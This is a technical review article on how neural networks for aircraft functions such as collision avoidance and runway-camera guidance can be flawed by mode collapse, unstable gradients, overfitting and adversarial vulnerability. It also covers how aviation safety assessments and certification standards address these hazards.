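# Training hazards of neural networks in safety-critical aircraft systems: mode collapse, vanishing and exploding gradients, overfitting and adversarial vulnerability

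## How a network for an aircraft is trained, and where training can go wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Aircraft engineers use networks where a function is hard to write down as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera picture, or where the exact version takes up too much memory. The network's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so a fault in the training can become a fault in the aircraft. Such a fault is a training hazard, and four of these hazards have names from general machine learning: mode collapse, vanishing or exploding gradients, overfitting and adversarial vulnerability.

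### Two aircraft functions

The first example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that issue warnings and advise manoeuvres. Its designers calculated a score for every advisory in every situation on a fine grid and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and issues the advisory with the best score. Even after heavy thinning, the table took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce it. The network takes seven inputs: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, a time τ, and the previous advisory. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and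 weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

Sources disagree about τ. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the time to the closest point of approach, while Julian and colleagues define it as the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues work with HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. Julian and Kochenderfer, who released HorizontalCAS, also give the vertical definition in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The vertical definition fits the other inputs better, because they describe the encounter only as seen from above, and without τ the network would have no information about height.

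The second example is a camera network. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the landing version. One network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a final calculation, which need not involve learning, turns the corners into the aircraft's position. In the taxiing version, the network takes an image from a wing-mounted camera and outputs the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline and its angle from it. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft.

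These networks vary widely in size. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. The network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels and has 32 hidden units in total, partly because a small network is quicker to verify.

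### What a network computes

A network works in layers. The first holds the inputs as a list of numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number in that list by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The collision networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Julian and Kochenderfer write the step from one layer to the next as

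x_{i+1} = max(0, W_i x_i + b_i)

where x_i is the list of numbers in layer i, W_i holds the weights and b_i the biases. The last layer leaves out the activation function, and its numbers are the output. The layers in between are the hidden layers.

Without the activation function, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, which cannot reproduce the collision table. When Julian and colleagues tried a linear fit, its typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores, so it did hardly better than predicting the average score every time.

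HorizontalCAS does the job with small networks. It fixes both speeds and uses a separate network for each combination of τ and previous advisory, so each network needs only three inputs. With five hidden layers of 25 units and five outputs, each network has 2,830 weights and biases.

### One training step

Both examples use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, called its label. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. A network with one input x, one hidden unit (weight w₁), one output (weight w₂) and no biases is small enough to follow by hand. In this case, x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and the label is 3.

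1. The forward pass computes the output. The hidden unit gives max(0, 2 × 1) = 2, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The loss measures how wrong that is. With squared error it is (1 − 3)² = 4.
3. The backward pass finds the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 with the output. Since w₂ multiplies a hidden value of 2, its gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. To reach w₁ the calculation has to go back through w₂, which gives −4 × 0.5 × 1 = −2.
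4. The update moves each weight against its gradient by a small fraction, the learning rate. At 0.05, w₂ becomes 0.9 and w₁ becomes 2.1. The output is now 1.89 and the loss has dropped to about 1.23.

The gradient for the earlier weight is a product, and every further layer adds factors to it.

In practice, each update uses the average loss over a batch of examples. Julian and Kochenderfer used batches of 512 and trained for 3,000 epochs, or complete passes through the data. Each network's data had 53,792 grid points, so training it took roughly 315,000 updates.

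### Labels, data splits and the frozen model

The table supplies the labels for the collision network, but somebody has to produce them for a camera network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong class names among the causes of poor performance. Bougacha and colleagues avoid most hand-labelling by rendering their images in flight simulators and virtual globes, where software can calculate the runway's position in each image. But a misalignment of a few metres at a runway corner still made a label unusable, and they had to correct the runway coordinates separately for each image source.

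Developers normally divide the examples into three sets. They compute the gradients from the training set. After each epoch they run the network on the validation set, without updating the weights, and use the results to choose settings such as the number of layers. They use the test set only at the end, for a final check on examples that played no part in those choices. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, want a quality or certification team to hold the test set so that the developers never see it. Keeping the sets separate takes care, because two pictures of the same runway taken a second apart are nearly identical. Bougacha and colleagues therefore split their data by airport, about half for training and half for testing, so that no runway in the test had appeared in training.

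The collision network deliberately departs from this. Christensen and colleagues used the entire table for training, validation and testing, arguing that the task is to memorise a known, finite function, so there are no unseen cases. That argument holds at the grid points, but in flight, as Julian and colleagues note, the measured values generally fall between them. For those values, the original table uses the nearest grid point. The network computes an output that tests on the grid have not checked, unless the system first rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point.

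Once the model is good enough, developers freeze it, so its weights no longer change. Durand and colleagues rule out the alternative, online learning, in which the network keeps adjusting itself in service, because the aircraft would be flying with an unverified model. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, add that any change to a frozen network means repeating the entire qualification, so developers must do work such as shrinking the network to fit the hardware before they freeze it. Any defects in the frozen weights also remain in every aircraft that uses them.

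### Where the four hazards enter

Mode collapse occurs when a model that should produce many kinds of output produces only some of them. It can occur before the runway network's training begins, when developers use a generative model (a network that produces new images) to enlarge the training set. If the generative model has collapsed, it may produce many similar images of a clear approach at noon, and the runway network then trains on a large set of images with little variety.

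Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in the backward pass. *Introduction to deep learning* (2020) traces both to the repeated multiplication in the worked example above. Multiplying repeatedly by factors smaller than one shrinks the gradient towards zero by the time it reaches the early layers, and factors well above one make it grow without bound.

Overfitting builds up over many updates as the weights fit chance details in the training examples. The network then performs well on the training data but worse on new data from the same conditions.

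An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong output. Networks are vulnerable to these inputs because ordinary training measures error only at the training examples. The National Academies spell out the assumption that an input lying between training examples should get an answer lying between theirs. Safety on all other inputs depends on this assumption, but nothing in the training step enforces it.

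### Faults that show and faults that stay hidden

Vanishing and exploding gradients are the easiest of the four hazards to notice. According to *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), vanishing gradients leave the early layers almost unchanged and training stagnates, while exploding gradients lead to numerical instability. A developer who watches the loss will usually see either problem during training. A mild case is harder to notice, because a network that stopped improving too early can look fully trained.

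The other three hazards leave a network that runs normally and gives plausible answers. Engineers will find overfitting only if the test data are truly separate from the training data, mode collapse only if they measure the variety of the outputs, and adversarial vulnerability only if they search for it. A low loss is weak reassurance even in collision avoidance, where the right answers are all known. Julian and colleagues trained a network with plain squared error as the loss. Its scores were accurate, but it reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a similar notional policy, and a verification tool then found thousands of situations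 in which the networks gave unsafe advice.

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, is the clearest camera-based case. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran it over 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It managed this in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated because the aircraft's own shadow crossed the camera image. The fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadow rendering. The failing runs all passed when the team gave the controller true positions instead of the network's estimates, so the fault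 lay in the network.

Retraining with the same settings and the same number of images, now drawn from a wide range of conditions, raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. This suggests that the problem came from the choice of images rather than the training step. It was probably not overfitting in the strict sense either, since it arose in conditions that the original images seem to have covered thinly.

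### Assurance levels

How much a hidden defect matters depends on what the function does in the aircraft. In aviation, each item has a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes the levels in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. They run from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect. A hazard analysis of the whole system assigns the level. In an illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, failure to detect the runway is rated major, level C, with a permitted probability of one in 10,000 approaches, whereas a wrong pitch angle is rated catastrophic, level A, at one in a billion. The runway network gets the milder rating in a design where it does not operate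 the controls directly and conventional subsystems monitor its output. A collision advisory has fewer such safeguards, and Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the intruder.

### The operational design domain

An assurance claim must also state the conditions under which the network is meant to work, such as weather, place and time of day. These conditions are called the operational design domain. For their runway detector, Bougacha and colleagues specify an aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the landing threshold, no more than 3 degrees to either side, on a vertical path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, in optimal weather, approaching a runway with standard threshold markings. For the collision network, the domain is just a range for each input. The domain determines what the data must cover. It is hard to specify for cameras, and one reason,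 which Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, is that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the conditions fully.

### Why requirements do not trace to weights

DO-178C calls for links in both directions between requirements, source code and tests. With conventional software, a reviewer can point to the lines that implement a requirement and ask why any other line is there. A network's code is a short routine of multiplications and additions that would look the same whether the network finds runways or avoids collisions. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but an algorithm set them and no reviewer can interpret them. When Julian and colleagues deleted the smallest weights from their collision-avoidance network, its advice changed in places scattered across the whole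 range of encounters, because a weight in an early layer can affect everything after it.

Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help much either. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage of a network. They argue that level D software can still meet the standard because the objectives for detailed, low-level requirements do not apply at that level, so the gap remains at levels C and above. European regulators are still consulting on guidance for learned systems. In September, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, presented documents that included Proposed Issue 03 of a concept paper.

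Durand and colleagues suggest tracing each requirement to the data instead, by mapping it to the examples used to teach it. But the National Academies observe that nobody can collect data for every possible input, so a specification made of examples is always incomplete. The collision network is an exception because its table gives the right answer at every grid point. An assessor can compare all these answers with the network's output without knowing what any single weight does.

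## Assessing training hazards before training begins

A safety analyst can work out what a badly trained network could do before any training begins. The analyst already knows what the function is for, what the aircraft does with its output and when in the flight it matters. Aviation safety assessment therefore starts at the level of the aircraft and works down. Training appears near the bottom, as one of several possible causes of a wrong output.

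### From a training fault to an effect on the aircraft

Take the earlier example of a collapsed generative model that supplies training images for the runway network. The path from there to the aircraft has five links:

1. **Training fault.** The generative model produces almost nothing but clear midday approaches.
2. **Defect in the network.** The runway network learns to rely on strong contrast between the white markings and the tarmac.
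3. **Wrong output.** At dusk the contrast is weak, and the network places the centreline five metres to the left of where it is.
4. **Failure of the function.** The controller steers towards the false centreline.
5. **Severity.** At taxiing speed a pilot notices and brakes. Just after touchdown, with no pilot, the aircraft may run off the side.

The path from cause to effect can stop at any step, because the aircraft may never land at dusk, for example, or another sensor may contradict the camera. Tracing the path back from an effect to its cause is also much harder than following it forwards. If the estimated centreline is five metres out, the cause could be mode collapse, overfitting or a badly placed label, and an investigator cannot tell which from the output alone.

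### Functional hazard assessment

A functional hazard assessment covers the last two links. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, describes the procedure in ARP4761A, the industry's guidelines for safety assessment. The analyst lists the functions of the aircraft or system and describes how each could fail. For each failure, the analyst records and rates the effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else aboard, usually in the worst phase of flight. Engineers do this first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. The ratings become safety objectives, and engineers later check the finished design against them.

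The severity rating determines a probability limit and a development assurance level. Dalla Corte gives the limits below for large helicopters.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit on hardware failures, per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, several deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few deaths or severe injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
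| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, non-fatal injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

A function can fail by stopping or by giving wrong results, and either is worse if nobody notices. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) studied a camera-based landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean had flown on a light aircraft in Florida. Their hazard analysis includes fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes. One tree starts from loss of landing guidance and another from erroneous guidance, both with no indication of the failure. They assessed the system for both pilot assistance and full autonomy, because a wrong output is more dangerous when no pilot can reject it.

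### The FAA's runway alignment study

The most detailed recent example is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at GE working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It analyses a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown, for instance when the pilot is incapacitated. It assigns the system level A, two levels above the level Durand and colleagues gave to a failure to detect the runway.

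The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each feeds its own perception subsystem. An input filter rejects images that fall outside what the network was trained for. The network uses the remaining images to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three subsystems' results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The system has two versions, only one of which allows a human to override it.

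Paul and colleagues used public data and a public model for the network. The model is the same size as the small taxiing network described earlier. The images come from a flight simulator and show a single runway from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna. There are 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing, split almost equally among morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The model's creators trained one network on each lighting condition and a fifth on all four. The table gives each network's squared-error loss on the test images.

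| Trained on | Tested on morning | Tested on afternoon | Tested on overcast | Tested on night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the network still performs four to six times worse at night than by day. Pooling the test images would give a loss of about 6.4 and hide the fact that night images account for over 60% of it. A shortage of night images is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the training set had over 45,000 of them. The image preparation may be part of the cause, because it keeps only the brightest pixels in each small square, and at night those could be lights rather than painted lines. Overfitting is another possibility, but test losses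 alone cannot show it.

The hazard assessment lists six failure conditions at three levels, and Paul and colleagues rate every one catastrophic:

- **Whole system:** loss of lateral steering, or incorrect lateral steering.
- **Perception subsystems:** loss of correction data from all three, or hazardously misleading data from the three combined.
- **Network:** a robustness failure, or an out-of-distribution input.

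In a robustness failure, the network gives wrong numbers for an image with noise, tilt or stretching that was missing from the training data, which leads to incorrect steering. An out-of-distribution input differs in its general nature, for example after a camera recalibration. The filter rejects it and the network produces no output, which can lead to loss of steering. Replacing a possibly wrong answer with a missing one helps only if the rest of the system handles a missing answer better, and in this assessment losing all three outputs is as severe as receiving misleading ones.

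The list, which Paul and colleagues describe as incomplete, omits mode collapse, unstable gradients and overfitting. For the failure modes of learned systems, they draw on a 2023 paper by Blood, Herbert and Wayne. They pair one network failure, lack of robustness, with an example of a training requirement. The training data must include altered images that cover all known "non-adversarial" variations that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This wording excludes deliberate attacks and variations the developer doesn't know about. The aircraft's own shadow disrupted TaxiNet, for example, but a developer who had not thought of shadows could have met the requirement without including any. Paul and colleagues treat the quality of the requirement as outside their scope.

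Another example requirement has a more obvious gap. It states that the perception subsystem must compute the aircraft's angle to the centreline but omits the distance, so a network that always got the distance wrong would still comply.

Their other mitigation, which acts after the network, requires the flight management system to announce a failure if the three subsystems all disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This can catch an error that affects each network differently. But if developers train all three on similar images, all three may make the same error at night and agree on a false position, which would not set off the alarm. Dalla Corte reports that EASA, in its guidance, asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. He adds that redundancy can allow a lower assurance level for conventional software, but not yet for learned systems.

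### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting with individual components. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail, then works out the effect of each failure nearby and on the whole system. If the analyst also ranks the failures by severity and probability together, engineers call it failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA).

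For machine learning, a ready-made list of failure modes appears in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). ECSS writes the standards for European space projects, and the handbook applies to all software except the most critical category. Its failure modes fall into two groups:

- **Function:** the component does not perform its function, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time.
- **Input and output:** there is too much or too little data, or a value is incorrect, out of range or of the wrong type.

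The handbook's example table applies the list to a function that calculates pressure and leaves the columns for causes and effects blank.

Most of these modes apply easily to the runway camera. Conventional software can check whether the network returned no position, returned it late, or received an image with rows missing. But a centreline position that is wrong by five metres passes these checks, because it arrives on time, in the right format and within range. Most dangerous results of the four training hazards are errors of this kind, so they fall into the same two rows, "performed wrongly" and "value incorrect".

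This follows from ECSS treating the model as the lowest unit of software and assuming that training raises no safety questions of its own. An analyst can therefore complete the table before anyone has chosen a model, but the analysis does not reach the level at which the training hazards differ. Overfitting and mode collapse can produce the same misplaced centreline but need different remedies, so a developer has to fill in the cause before choosing one.

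ECSS is stricter than the FAA study about redundancy. It recommends against using one machine-learning component to compensate for another, to avoid failures with a common cause. Under that rule, the three runway networks could not back each other up.

### Feeding the analysis back into training

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of component failures. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then the system states that could lead to them, then the control actions that could cause those states. Engineers normally apply STPA to a design with separate controllers that they can examine individually, but a network that converts sensor readings directly into motor commands has no separate controllers.

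In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. They divide the mission into phases, test the trained network on each phase with added disturbances, and use the failures to change the training.

Their test case is a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. The losses include injury and damage to the drone. One of the three hazards is flying closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation of 0.25 metres. The unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance are failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that is not there, reacting too late and reacting too weakly. After 20 million training steps, the team had the drone fly around a single tree in increasing wind:

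| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak, and they attribute those manoeuvres to training with too little wind. They added training stages with progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Their analysis therefore starts with an effect on the aircraft and ends with a change in training, a step the space handbook leaves out. But they leave the results of the retraining to future work, so it is unclear whether the change helped.

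The success rate is also a poor measure of the hazard. In still air, the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs but broke the minimum separation along the way, which the team lists as a hazard. They still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Twenty successes in 20 runs is also weak evidence, because a drone that failed 14% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 20.

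### A worked table for the runway camera

No published aviation analysis seems to pair all four training hazards with remedies. The table below illustrates such a pairing for the runway camera, using plausible cases rather than findings. It assumes that the network guides the aircraft just after touchdown with no pilot to correct it.

| Training hazard | Cause | How it shows in training | Does ordinary test accuracy reveal it? | Effect on the aircraft | Remedy |
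|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | The image generator produces mostly clear midday approaches | The runway network's loss falls normally; only a check on the variety of the generated images shows the fault | Not if the test images come from the same generator | False or missing centreline at dusk; incorrect or lost steering | Measure variety, add real images, or train the generator with a loss term that rewards variety |
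| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Repeated multiplication in the backward pass | The loss stops falling early, or jumps and becomes unusable | Usually; a mild case may pass if the required accuracy is low | Imprecise position; the aircraft wanders about the centreline | Normalisation, a suitable activation function, a limit on gradient size |
| Overfitting | Too few different runways for the number of weights and updates | Training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises | Yes, if the test runways are absent from the training data | False centreline at an unfamiliar airport; incorrect steering | More varied data, a smaller network, or stopping training earlier |
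| Adversarial vulnerability | Training measures error only at the training images | No sign | No | Someone places a pattern near the runway that shifts the estimated centreline; incorrect steering | Adversarial training, and a search for harmful inputs before approval |

The aircraft effects are nearly the same in every row, so developers cannot use severity to decide which training fault to worry about most. The rows differ mainly in how likely somebody is to notice the fault before the network flies. By that measure, adversarial vulnerability is probably the most worrying fault where an attacker could get near the runway or the camera.

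Several of the remedies work only if developers write them down before training. For example, a split by airport has to be decided before using any of the images. Aircraft engineers already divide a system's requirements between hardware and software. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a third category, data requirements, to record decisions made before training. Data requirements always stay attached to a software or hardware item, because nobody could verify an item made of data requirements alone.

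### Whether a training fault is a hazard

The illustrative table has no column for probability, and a safety engineer could object that the entries in its first column are not hazards. Senczyszyn and colleagues cite a rule from the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas that a hazard is a state of the system, not a cause inside a component. By that rule, overfitting is a possible cause of a hazard, such as an aircraft heading off the runway, rather than a hazard itself. The FAA study uses the word similarly, for conditions defined by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

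The missing probability is a more substantial objection. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will wear out, but a frozen network does not wear out. It always gives the same output for the same image, so an overfitted network is wrong about certain images from the day it is approved. Dalla Corte notes that the probability limits currently apply only to hardware, because regulators treat only hardware as failing at random. On this view, a training fault is a development error and has no failure rate to enter in the table.

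No software error has a failure rate, but aviation has never ignored software errors for that reason. It handles them through development assurance, which sets how much planning, review and independent checking the developers must do at each level. At level A, for instance, people who did not write the software must verify it. A training fault can therefore count in the assessment without a failure rate, but the development process must include a step where somebody looks for it.

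Balduzzi and colleagues looked for such points in DO-178C. Where the standard calls for a review of the detailed requirements, they would review the network's design and its training and validation data. Where it calls for verification of the code, they would want evidence of the network's robustness and of the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. They would then test the network on a third, independent data set, first in the training environment and then on the aircraft's computer. These checks should reveal overfitting, and the data review should reveal a collapsed image generator if the reviewers measure how varied the images are.

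But the comparison with software is limited, because reviewers of conventional code expect to correct the errors they find, whereas a network keeps some errors no matter how well its developers train it. Paul and colleagues call a wrong answer to an ordinary but unfamiliar image "acceptable" behaviour for a model, but still class it as a failure condition because it can lead to a catastrophic failure of the system. Since some errors will remain, their frequency matters again.

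Under EASA's concept paper, in the version Dalla Corte describes, a developer whose safety assessment is quantitative should use the network's measured performance to make a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur. This estimate depends on how operators use the aircraft. For example, if a network misplaces the centreline on 2% of dusk landings, and one landing in 20 takes place at dusk, it fails on one landing in 1,000. If the airline moves more flights to the evening, the failure rate rises even though the network's weights stay the same. The open questions Paul and colleagues list include how to give a network a failure probability like a sensor's.

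The objection is right about terminology, since a hazard assessment should list lost or incorrect steering as the hazards, and overfitting and the other training problems as possible causes. But that does not justify leaving training out of the analysis, as the space handbook does. In the FAA study, the only requirement on the network itself that addresses misleading steering data concerns the training images.

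## Mode collapse in synthetic data and in the network's own outputs

If the training data must include rare conditions, the developer has to find images of them. Flight tests are expensive, and some situations are too dangerous to fly on purpose. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, from Saab and Mälardalen University in Sweden, conclude in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that aircraft developers need synthetic images. They also cite a finding that training on synthetic images and then on real ones worked better than training on either alone.

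Such images come from either a simulator or a generative model. With a simulator, developers can render images from a description of the scene, as Bougacha and colleagues did for landings, and set the weather and the position of the sun. According to Forsberg and colleagues, most of these simulators imitate ordinary cameras, although an aircraft flying in snow or fog will probably also need infrared sensors. A generative model learns from existing pictures, so developers do not have to describe what a wet runway looks like. However, they cannot directly control how often one appears, and mode collapse can follow.

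### How a generative adversarial network trains

The type of generative model best known for mode collapse is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them:

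1. The software draws a batch of real images, and the generator produces a batch of its own.
2. An update to the discriminator's weights raises its output for the real images and lowers it for the generated ones.
3. An update to the generator's weights raises the discriminator's output for the generated images. The gradient for this step passes back through the discriminator into the generator.

Written as one formula, this is a minimax objective, which the discriminator D maximises and the generator G minimises:

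min_G max_D  E_real[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up a share p of the real images and a share q of the generated ones. Its contribution to the formula is p log D + q log(1 − D), which is largest when D = p/(p + q). Substituting this optimal D into the formula gives 2 JS − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and the generated images. Training the generator against an optimal discriminator therefore amounts to making JS small.

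JS is built from another measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two sets of shares P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all kinds of image. JS compares both P and Q with their average M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

### Why a rare condition is cheap to drop

Suppose 95% of the real pictures show a clear runway and 5% show a wet one, and the generator produces only clear ones. The average M is then 97.5% clear and 2.5% wet, and

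JS = ½ [0.95 ln(0.95/0.975) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.025)] + ½ ln(1/0.975) ≈ 0.018

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.693, which two sets with nothing in common would reach. Losing wet runways altogether therefore costs the generator less than 3% of the worst possible score. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real to the generated images is infinite, because it contains the term 0.05 ln(0.05/0).

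The same scoring method applies to other generators. The generator in the third row of the table produces pictures meant to show wet runways, but the discriminator can always recognise them as fake.

| Generator's output | JS (nats) | KL from real to generated (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% clear, 5% wet | 0 | 0 |
| Clear only | 0.018 | Infinite |
| 95% clear, 5% failed attempts at wet | 0.035 | Infinite |
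| 99.9% clear, 0.1% wet | 0.016 | 0.15 |

A poor attempt at wet runways scores about twice as badly as no attempt. Early in training every image is poor, and the generator trains far more on common conditions than on rare ones, so it can settle on the common ones before it produces a convincing wet runway. It is then difficult for the generator to recover, because it learns only from the discriminator's scores for images it has produced. If none of those images shows a wet runway, nothing in the gradient pushes the generator towards producing one. Real discriminators are never perfect, so the figures show which way the objective pushes the generator rather than how a given training run will end.

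The loss can carry over to the runway network. Suppose a developer has 2,000 real images, 100 of which show wet runways, and adds 18,000 from the collapsed generator, none of which do. The share of wet-runway images drops from 5% to 0.5%.

### Averaging several right answers

A network can also lose variety by averaging, which people sometimes mistake for mode collapse. Suppose an intruder is dead ahead, and turning left or right at 3 degrees per second would be equally safe. Half the training examples say −3 and half say +3. If the network outputs a single turn rate a, its average squared error is

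½(a + 3)² + ½(a − 3)² = a² + 9

The minimum is at a = 0, so the network is trained to fly straight at the intruder. Always turning left would be safe, but its error is 18, twice the error at a = 0. A collapsed model would always give one of the two right answers, but this network gives their average, which appears nowhere in the data. A similar problem arises with a runway camera if its input doesn't indicate which of two parallel runways the aircraft has been cleared for, because the position with the smallest squared error is on the grass between them.

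The examples already contain both answers, so more data would not help here. The output has to be able to represent more than one answer. The collision network does this by scoring each advisory separately, which also helps where the table switches from strong left to strong right between neighbouring situations. A ReLU network's outputs change continuously with its inputs, so a single turn-rate output would have to pass through zero between −3 and +3. With separate scores, the advisory can jump from one to the other when one score overtakes another.

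The network's own outputs can collapse even when it scores each advisory separately. For example, it could almost never issue "weak right" because that score always comes out slightly too low. This is easy to check by comparing how often each advisory is best in the table with how often the network chooses it. In an extreme case with a different cause, a deep and narrow network gives the same output for every input because signals die out between layers.

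### Losing a rare condition over repeated training

A rare condition can also disappear gradually when developers train each new generator partly on the output of the last one. This can happen with any type of generative model, because every round draws a limited sample, which is most likely to miss rare examples. If a condition makes up 1.25% of the data, a random sample of 128 examples has a 20% chance of containing none of it.

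Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) measured this loss over six rounds in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch on 128 examples. A fixed number of these were fresh real examples, and the rest came from the previous round's model, with random noise added in some experiments. They tested ten kinds of model on two-dimensional points, including a GAN and several diffusion models. They then used small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one.

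They tracked both the share of bags and the share of typical bags, which they called the core. A picture belonged to the core if a fixed classifier scored it at least as bag-like as the median real bag. A run of six rounds counted as a failure if the final model produced core bags at less than half their real rate. With bags at 20% of the real data, the results were:

| Noise added to generated pictures | Fresh real examples out of 128 | Runs | Runs that failed |
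|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 192 | 42.2% |
| No | 72 | 576 | 8.9% |
| Yes | 72 | 192 | 35.4% |
| Yes | 112 | 576 | 7.8% |

Rarer bags fared worse. At shares between 1.25% and 12.5%, without noise, 15 of the 16 settings had a failure rate above 20%.

A simple count of bags would have missed much of this. With noise and 72 fresh examples, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had dropped to 57% of their real share, compared with 82% without noise. The noise made the classifier label some T-shirts as bags and blurred typical bags into untypical ones. In each round, it raised the share of recycled pictures labelled as bags by an average of 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of typical bags by 3.7 points. A developer who monitors only the percentage of images labelled "wet runway" could be misled in the same way.

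Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict failures without running hundreds of six-round chains. They treated the number of rare examples in the training set as a state, used single retrainings to estimate how a model responds to each state, and calculated the probabilities over six rounds. On the four picture settings above, the forecasts were off by 3.1 percentage points on average. On the two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points for nine kinds of model but 16.4 for a standard version of DDIM, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampling method. DDIM's outputs drifted further from the real data with every round, which a single retraining could not reveal.

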